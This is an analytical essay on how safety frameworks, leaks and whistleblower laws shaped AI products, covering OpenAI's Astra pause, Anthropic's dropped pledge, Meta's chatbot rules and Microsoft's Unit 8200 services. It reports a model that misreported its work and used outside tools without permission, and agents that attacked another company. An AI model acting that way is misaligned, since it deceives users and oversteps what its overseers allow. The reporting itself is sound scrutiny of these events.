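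### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The rule was to "halt further development", but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It paused the parts that failed its new security rules and continued with the rest. There are two reasonable defences of this. In early August OpenAI had neither confirmed nor ruled out that the model was Critical, so arguably the rule did not fully apply yet. The halt was also supposed to last only until OpenAI had specified strong enough standards, which it was doing.

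The second defence also exposes the rule's main weakness. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still promising an update on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it announced Astra's results. OpenAI therefore worked out much of what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release, and then judged for itself that Astra passed. Executives in that position have a strong incentive to write standards that the model can meet, though these standards may well have been good.

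Still, OpenAI could have called the early results inconclusive and carried on until it was sure. Boaz Barak, one of its safety researchers, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", and in this respect his description was fair.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI dropped the plan after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

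The model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It had also become more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

Explaining the decision to the Journal, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and making it persistent enough to finish when it runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly improved in persistence (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*). The overstepping may therefore have been a side effect of a change that users wanted.

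OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI's customers therefore waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an upgrade and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### What caused the two decisions

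In both cases, the answer to the first two of the five questions is clearly yes. Delaying Astra and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra were product decisions, and the test results came first. On the third question, OpenAI publicly attributed both decisions to the tests. This evidence is better than the evidence for most of the cases since Maven, but nearly all of it comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in looking careful.

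The fourth question, about what else pushed the same way, is harder because so much happened at once.

Researchers' judgement mattered most in the cancellation. Nobody outside OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company had no embarrassing incident to respond to. If the researchers had not tested for dishonesty and overstepping, or had played down what they found, OpenAI would very probably have released the model in October. Judgement also mattered for Astra because someone had to decide how to treat the incomplete evidence in early August.

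The written rule had a clearer effect on Astra. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a requirement of the framework. It is less clear that a rule determined what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the framework's thresholds measures dishonesty, although the framework does require safeguards against misbehaviour by highly capable models and gives lying to a user as an example of evidence that a model doesn't follow instructions reliably. But the press reports mention only the company's "standards" and don't identify which one the model failed.

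The July break-in probably explains the two-week pause on its own. It also made what followed more likely, because executives who had just seen their agents attack another company had good reason to take a warning about the next model seriously. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have responded to Astra's results by tightening security without publicly slowing down.

By 10 August members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* mentions a threat of Senate action by Bernie Sanders. This political pressure may explain why OpenAI publicised its caution so thoroughly, but it is a poor explanation for the timing of the first announcement, which came the day after OpenAI finished assessing the results.

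OpenAI's staff were uneasy too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September some employees had resigned and warnings from former researchers had spread widely online. At a staff meeting, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui also points to a shortage of computing power as a less principled reason for going slowly. Astra was using so much that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. No report connects this shortage to the cancellation later that month, but it would have made a delay somewhat easier to accept.

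The fifth question is whether the change lasted. The delays to particular models did not last, and nobody involved seems to have intended them to. The new security and monitoring rules may last longer. On the day news of the cancellation broke, OpenAI also proposed requiring labs to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this documentation with the "safety cases" that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI.

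It is somewhat unclear who will apply these rules. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Engineers' ethics or quality control?

Pearl thought that GPT-6.1 Astra was simply "a faulty product, so OpenAI, to its credit, didn't ship it". This view has considerable merit. An AI agent that lies about its work and uses tools without permission is bad for paying customers. When a car maker holds back a model with faulty brakes, people don't usually call the test drivers conscientious objectors. OpenAI's researchers did the job they were paid to do, and there are no reports that anyone refused work, resigned or organised a petition to stop this release.

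OpenAI's researchers were arguably practising ethics, because they did roughly what engineers should do under the ACM code when they find signs of risk, whether or not any of them had read it. Their work also required moral judgement, because no test can determine how much dishonesty is too much. Most of what the codes require is ordinary careful work. A definition of ethics that covers only protest would leave out cases where an engineer's first warning is heeded and there is no need to resign.

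The two views are compatible, since good quality control is often how engineers protect the public. It is more useful to ask what happens when safety and sales conflict. GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy test, because customers want honesty and respect for permission. Astra was a harder one, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws is valuable to its buyers, while the danger falls largely on others. OpenAI accepted a delay of several weeks and extra running costs to reduce that danger, but it did not give up the product.

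The same comparison applies to ChatGPT's adult mode, which OpenAI shelved only after technical failures and commercial doubts added to its advisers' objections. In 2026 OpenAI was willing to hold back products that it considered defective or insufficiently protected. That safeguard depends on researchers who feel free to report bad results, which is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October attracted so much attention. These decisions don't show what OpenAI would do if a model worked well and customers wanted it, but the researchers still thought it too dangerous to release at all.

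### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had once made the strongest promise of this kind. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. On this view, a careful lab that stops leaves the most advanced models to less careful companies and loses the chance to study those models itself, so the world is no safer. The military cases give this displacement argument some support, since the Pentagon found new suppliers almost as soon as Anthropic refused.

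OpenAI concedes less to the same argument in its framework. It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. According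 to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so presumably not all of them wanted Anthropic to pause.

The events of August seem to count against Anthropic's argument. OpenAI alone paused some of its training for two weeks, and it still released its most capable model at the start of September. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had a written duty to halt and Anthropic did not, but that may not explain why only OpenAI slowed down, because OpenAI had also just had a serious break-in and had a model that might be Critical. A two-week pause is also weak evidence of what would happen to a lab that stopped for a year, which Anthropic's old promise could in principle have required.

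The episode is more damaging to the idea that a company code can bind the company that wrote it. Anthropic's promise mattered most when it would be hardest to keep, with rivals close behind and safety research lagging, and Anthropic removed it as that situation approached. An engineer there who thinks training should stop can still say so, but can no longer cite the old commitment. OpenAI's executives could make a similar change, because they have the final say on amendments to the Preparedness Framework unless the board steps in.

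The law now limits this freedom slightly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. But developers may still revise their frameworks, and Anthropic dropped its promise the month after the California law took effect.

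## Leaks and whistleblowing that changed AI products

OpenAI held back its models in 2026 because executives acted on what their researchers found. When executives won't act, an employee can take the problem outside the company. In August and September 2025, journalists with inside information got Meta to delete rules that had let its chatbots flirt with children, and Microsoft to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. Employees at both companies had objected long before but won much less. Leakers take a legal risk, though, and the newest AI whistleblower laws would do little to protect anyone who leaked stories like these.

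### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used the document, which was more than 200 pages long, to decide what behaviour to accept from the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One response listed as acceptable was a gushing compliment about the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did ban describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

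The document was a company code that permitted the harm. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. A reviewer who checked a flirtatious chatbot against these rules would have had no grounds to stop it. An engineer who found the examples revolting could have cited the ACM code's duty to report risks, but nothing obliged Meta's managers to take that into account.

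Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Reuters sent questions in early August, and before the story ran, Meta deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them. Perhaps the reviewers skimmed a very long document and missed the worst parts, but that would also reflect badly on the review.

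Meta kept other passages that Reuters had asked about. One allowed its assistant to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Another allowed it to write a false story about a living member of the British royal family if it added a disclaimer. Meta declined to share the updated document, so outsiders can't check what else it changed.

Further limits followed over the next year. At the end of August 2025 Meta began training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide and self-harm with them, according to Singh's *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report* (2025). It also temporarily blocked teenagers from using some AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities). The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) lists "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" among them. A second Meta spokesperson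 admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

In October 2025 two Meta executives, Mosseri and Wang (2025), announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off one-to-one chats with AI characters. On 23 January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause was still in place around June, according to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Teenagers can still use the company's general assistant. According to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, Meta extended parental supervision to its separate AI app on 5 October 2026, letting parents see the topics a teenager has raised in the past week but not the conversations.

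### What Meta's safety staff had already tried

Senior Meta employees warned about sexual chatbots in early 2024, when the company was releasing them. Their emails became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, as Reuters reported in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic characters under 18 for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.

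The objectors seem to have won that argument. According to a February 2024 message, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also thought adults should not have romantic chats with underage characters, and that at least younger teenagers should not have explicit chats.

One Meta employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the AI group's leaders had refused and said it was Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and predicted a backlash.

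The state selected the documents to support its case, and Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. None of the documents cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg. But the employees were writing to each other at the time, with no reason to expect anyone else to read the messages, which makes them more believable than most later accounts of who said what.

Nineteen months after the March 2024 message, Meta announced a control that let parents turn off only its AI characters. The staff had asked for a way to turn off generative AI altogether.

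Meta's leaders already knew most of what was leaked. The leak mainly made it riskier for them to do nothing. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records for a congressional investigation. The *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) complained that the company had made "retractions only after this alarming content came to light".

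The form of the evidence probably mattered too. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. Meta restricted some of this but didn't change its written rules. Written permission from a company's own lawyers is much harder to explain away than a misbehaving chatbot, which the company can describe as a malfunction.

The evidence that the leak led Meta to delete the passages is strong, because Meta said it removed them after Reuters asked about them. The evidence that the leak led to the January 2026 pause is weaker. Meta attributed the pause to its work on new characters, and New Mexico's lawsuit may have mattered more by then, since it was due to go to trial the next month. Reuters also did not say who supplied the document, so the source may not have been an engineer acting on conscience.

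Probably only a limited number of teenagers moved to other companion apps. Character.AI, one of the best known, announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Teenagers can still find smaller apps with weak age checks, but those apps are not built into Instagram.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's company code supported the objectors, because its standard terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By May 2025, employees and outsiders had complained for months about the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, during the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) reported that its review had not found any use that broke its terms.

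On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in both the company and Israeli intelligence. On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, and on 25 September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

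Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). He wrote that the reviewers searched Microsoft's own financial statements, documents and emails, but not the Israeli data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had broken Microsoft's terms, according to Davies and Abraham's *Israel/OPT* (2025).

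If the evidence was in Microsoft's own records, why did the first review miss it? Microsoft's explanation was that the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". This is plausible, because investigators find more when they know which unit to look at and what it was storing. Missing the evidence was still embarrassing for a company with a large human rights programme. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group, pointed out in a shareholder proposal that a newspaper had found the misuse when Microsoft's own checks had not.

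### Leaked documents or staff protests?

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, had campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts since 2024. In August 2025 its supporters camped at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, and on 26 August some of them occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president.

Microsoft dismissed four workers after the sit-in and had dismissed others before it. Smith told staff that anyone who broke into an office and occupied it would lose their job, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Defends Firings Over Office Sit-In, Commissions Probe Into Israel Surveillance Allegations*. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that a dozen employees were fired or arrested over the protests.

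The group claimed the September decision as a victory. Hossam Nasr, one of its organisers, said in a statement that Microsoft had acted "within less than a month of our sit-in", according to a Verge report reproduced by Techyes.

The leak explains the timing and scope of Microsoft's decision better than the protests do. Microsoft started its new review nine days after the Guardian's story and eleven days before the sit-in. Protesters wanted Microsoft to end all its business with the Israeli military, but the company disabled roughly what the Guardian had documented and kept its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith thanked the Guardian and gave the protesters no credit, but this is weaker evidence because he would have been reluctant to praise people he had just fired.

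Still, the protests probably helped. Microsoft had already carried out one review partly because employees were worried, and Smith addressed his explanation to employees, writing that he knew many of them cared about the issue. Microsoft would very probably have gone on serving Unit 8200 if the Guardian hadn't produced its evidence. Given that evidence, it would probably have acted even without the protests, though perhaps later and with less publicity.

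The leakers also fared better than the protesters. Microsoft knew who the protesters in its president's office were, but it has not publicly named anyone who spoke to the Guardian. Readers can't judge an anonymous source's motives or press for details, though in this case the company's own records made up for much of that.

The wider effect was modest. The Guardian's intelligence sources said Unit 8200 had quickly moved its archive and planned to use Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft's decision may have done little more than inconvenience the unit. Nasr said the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the military remained, and protesters were still calling on the company to cut its ties a year later, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

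Microsoft's internal procedures changed more. The company finished its inquiry in June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged, according to Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that Microsoft promised better checks before it signs national security contracts. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* adds that employees would get new channels for reporting concerns. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* calls the company's human rights checks "on-going and adaptive", and they did change after the Guardian's story. Microsoft's general manager in Israel lost the job in May 2026, according to reports cited by EFF, a digital rights group, although another account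 said only that the manager was leaving.

Microsoft also promised to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This may be the most useful reform. A new hotline would do little for an engineer with a clearance from the customer's government, who may know exactly what the customer is doing but be legally unable to tell managers in Redmond.

### When internal reports fail

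Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives on 13 March 2018. According to a report in The Information that December, he warned that a test car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that backup drivers were poorly trained. Miller wanted Uber to take most of its cars off the road and put two people in each remaining car. Uber had cut the crew from two to one in autumn 2017.

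Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the lone operator had been looking at a phone. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber suspended its tests. When it returned to public roads in December, it used fewer cars and put two people in each, much as Miller had proposed.

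Going public might not have saved Herzberg. A reporter would have had only five days to check the story, and Arizona had deliberately kept its rules on self-driving tests light, so no regulator was likely to step in. Only Uber could have acted fast enough. It needed a rule that let someone stop the cars before investigating, much like OpenAI's 2026 rule for serious monitoring alarms.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to the Wall Street Journal. On 14 September 2021 the Journal reported Facebook's own findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook objected that the most alarming figures covered only girls who already worried about their bodies. Thirteen days after the story, the company paused work on Instagram Kids, a version of the app for children under 13.

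Facebook had ignored earlier opposition to Instagram Kids. BuzzFeed News revealed the project in March 2021, and in May 44 attorneys general asked the company to abandon it. The attorneys general could argue that the product might hurt children, but Haugen's documents showed that Facebook's researchers had found harm among teenagers already using Instagram. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said he still thought the idea was right, but Meta does not appear to have revived the project.

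Meta's and Facebook's leaders already had plenty of warnings, so one more internal report would probably have achieved little. Outside disclosure worked because it brought in senators, prosecutors and parents, whom the leaders could not ignore as easily. Microsoft's executives, by contrast, say they did not know what Unit 8200 was storing, and the Guardian's sources outside the company had information that Microsoft had promised not to look at. When a company has made such a promise, even a sympathetic manager may be unable to confirm an engineer's suspicion.

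Outside disclosure also seems to work best when the remedy costs the company little. Meta deleted some text, Microsoft disabled a few subscriptions, and Facebook postponed an app that nobody was using yet. Haugen's documents also described how Facebook's ranking algorithm rewarded angry posts. That problem would have cost much more to fix, and the company made no comparable concession on it.

Companies also respond to leaks by limiting what employees can see. In October 2021 The New York Times reported that Facebook had closed some internal discussion groups about platform safety to most of its staff. Such limits make another leak less likely, but they also mean that fewer engineers find out about problems.

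### From non-disparagement terms to a right to warn

Haugen relied partly on a law meant to protect investors. She told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled its shareholders, because federal law had no general protection for employees who reported that a product was hurting teenagers.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign and thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

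Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken anyone's vested equity. Within a week, OpenAI told most former employees it was releasing them from the promise. No product changed, but this was another case in which a leak led within days to a change that a private objection had not achieved.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter entitled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to do four things:

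1. Stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks.

2. Let employees report such concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

3. Support a culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.

4. Not retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

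Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many dangers from AI are not yet illegal. This is a good argument. If no law forbids training a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, whistleblower laws may not protect an engineer who reports it.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. An engineer sees only part of the evidence and may be wrong, and a document about a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers as well as the public. The signatories partly acknowledged these risks by treating publication as a last resort. But the risk of misuse is also a reason to give employees a competent authority to report to, so that they don't have to choose between their manager and a newspaper. No leading lab is known to have adopted all four requests.

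### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI developers specifically. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that also cover some dangers to the public, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the AI Act.

| Law | People covered | What they can report | Where they can report it |
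|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees whose work concerns the most serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI safety rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| New York's general labour law | Current and former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, normally after trying the employer |
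| Illinois's general whistleblower law | Employees | Much the same as in New York | A supervisor or public body |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU laws | The employer, an authority or, in some cases, the public |

California defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The AI must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

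The law is well suited to a safety researcher at OpenAI who believes the company is about to release a model with dangerous cyber abilities and poor safeguards. The researcher can tell the attorney general, and OpenAI can't enforce a contract that forbids it. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever reports a concern through it. If the company retaliates, the researcher can sue and recover legal fees.

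SB 53 would have given almost no protection to most of the people whose warnings mattered in the earlier cases. Neither a chatbot that flirts with children nor a car that might kill one pedestrian counts as a catastrophic risk under it. Engineers outside safety work must usually rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a manager. Neither law generally protects an employee who sends confidential files to a journalist. SB 53 also doesn't list independent evaluators among those to whom employees can report, although contact with one was reportedly an issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

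New York's new law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section like California's. The state's general labour law is in some ways better for engineers, because it protects them even if they don't work on safety and can't show that a danger could kill dozens of people. Miller's warning about Uber's cars would arguably have qualified for this protection. From 2028, Illinois will add a different safeguard by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who interviews engineers might hear about problems that nobody wanted to report formally.

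Only the EU gives substantial protection to people who go public. It protects them if they have reported to an authority that has not taken appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and the EU whistleblower directive's protection for reports about the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. But a report must concern a breach of law, so engineers can't report a company for breaking the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until those duties apply, in December 2027 or later.

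The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors in every state who report a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids it. They could report to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and could seek reinstatement and double back pay if they suffered retaliation. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027.

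Protesters such as those at Microsoft get little help from any of these laws. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but it protects them much less when they object to a customer, and it generally doesn't protect them when they occupy an office.

No employee is publicly known to have reported an AI company under SB 53 or the EU's new protection. In February 2026 The Midas Project, an outside watchdog group working from published documents, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denied. Employees may well have made reports in confidence, as the system is meant to work. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about such reports every year from 2027, which should give the first indication of whether anyone is using the law.

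## How much an engineer can do inside a frontier lab

Whistleblower laws protect engineers who have decided to report a danger, but most worried engineers start with something smaller, such as talking to a colleague or asking for different work. An engineer at a frontier lab can reveal a dangerous project to outsiders but can rarely stop it alone. In 2026 the most sought-after researchers seem to have shifted OpenAI's position on regulation. There is less evidence that they changed its products, and they could lose their bargaining power as AI does more of their work.

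### What worried engineers do

In February and March 2019, the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 British technology workers for the think tank Doteveryone. Miller and Coldicutt (2019) reported in *People, Power and Technology* that people working in AI were about twice as likely as technology workers in general to have seen a decision they thought could harm people or society.

| | All technology workers | Those in AI |
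|---|---|---|
| Saw a potentially harmful decision | 28% | 59% |
| Left a company over it, as a share of those who saw one | 18% | 27% |
| Left a company over it, as a share of everyone | 5% | 16% |
| Reported a concern and had it resolved satisfactorily | 79% | 93% |

The last row covers only people who reported a concern. About half of those who saw a harmful decision raised it with a colleague, and about half raised it with a manager or the personnel department. Only 10% did nothing. About 29% said they had gone to an outside body, which seems surprisingly high.

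The AI figures are hard to reconcile, because 93% of reported concerns were "resolved" but more than a quarter of the people who saw a problem quit. Perhaps those who quit had never reported the problem, or were thinking of a different occasion. "Resolved" may also mean that a manager's explanation satisfied the worker, with no change to the product. Only 287 people in the whole survey had seen a harmful decision, so the AI percentages are based on a small group, most of whom probably did quite different work from engineers at today's frontier labs.

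Only 2% of the same workers thought a voluntary commitment, such as a Hippocratic oath for technology, would be the most effective way to prevent harm. Technology workers as a whole preferred regulation, while those in AI preferred company policies.

For a newer survey, researchers in Oslo had 421 developers questioned in 2024 and published the results in January 2026. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on for their current employer, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedoms, such as one for surveilling citizens.

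*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens after an engineer objects, using 115 survey responses collected between May and August 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The participants volunteered because they had ethical concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

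How much an engineer could do depended heavily on what the company wanted. One engineer reported a bug in safety simulations for cranes, and the company investigated eagerly because crane accidents had been in the news. On another project, the same engineer objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. The client said she didn't care, a manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

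Another participant worried that a face identification project would lead to surveillance. He argued to his managers that the team was too short-staffed for it, and persuaded them to switch to the easier task of checking whether two photos showed the same person. Anyone who later read the project's records would conclude that ethics had nothing to do with the change. Such cases give good reason to think that the public record understates what individual engineers achieve.

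Refusals had mixed results. An engineer told a manager to "write me up or fire me" over a rushed update to hospital software, and management reconsidered the update. A contractor who turned down unethical work learned that the company had hired someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly. Another respondent deliberately did a bad job on a tool for getting past spam filters. One interviewee cited the organisation's own code of ethics when trying to close a project. When the same person raised an ethical concern, a director told them that their career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

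Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for frontier labs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, xAI and Meta to take an anonymous survey and plans to publish a report. For now the only evidence comes from interviews. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that many of the insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system.

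### One person to disclose, many to refuse

An engineer who wants outsiders to know about a project needs evidence and someone to give it to, but doesn't need colleagues to agree. Stopping the project by refusing to build it is harder, because enough people must refuse that managers can't reassign the work. For routine programming that might mean most of a department, but sometimes one person is enough. One respondent to Widder and colleagues' survey was the only competent developer on a project and thought it must have collapsed after he left.

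Insiders disclose concerns fairly often. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also followed six earlier, named whistleblowers. Three of them founded organisations that work on AI accountability, one still had the same employer, and one had won a legal case but could not find work.

A made-up example shows why the number of people who know about a project matters. Suppose each engineer who knows has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others. With *n* engineers, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95% for 60 engineers and 23% for five. Now suppose managers can replace up to nine engineers, so the work stops only if at least ten refuse to do it. The chance that ten or more of the 60 object is less than one in a thousand.

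Engineers don't decide independently, though. People at one lab chose the same employer, passed the same interviews and hear the same arguments at work, and some of those with the strongest objections have already left. Suppose, for example, that no engineer objects to half of all projects, and each engineer has a 10% chance of objecting to any project in the other half, so that the average chance of objecting is still 5%.

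| Illustration | Five engineers, at least one objects | 60 engineers, at least one objects | 60 engineers, at least ten object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 23% | 95% | 0.07% |
| Attitudes are shared | 20% | 50% | 3.7% |

When engineers share attitudes, a large team is much less likely to include someone who would disclose wrongdoing alone, but ten people are about 50 times more likely to refuse together. A lab that hires like-minded people therefore loses much of the protection a large staff gives against secret wrongdoing. But if a project offends their shared values, the lab may face a revolt, as Google did over Maven.

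Even when engineers object, a company may not change its decision. Meta's staff asked for parental controls on its chatbots, and its leaders refused. If only one in ten products changed after an objection, the 95% chance of an objection in the example would mean a less than 10% chance that the product changed.

In a large enough team, some objector will probably mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, and may leak details that help attackers. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the most alarmed member decides for everyone. Requiring many people to refuse together guards against one person's bad judgement, but it fails when only two or three people understand the danger.

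*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a way to organise a mass refusal. Researchers at seven American and Chinese labs would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for some number of months, but only once enough of their peers had promised the same. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab without naming the labs.

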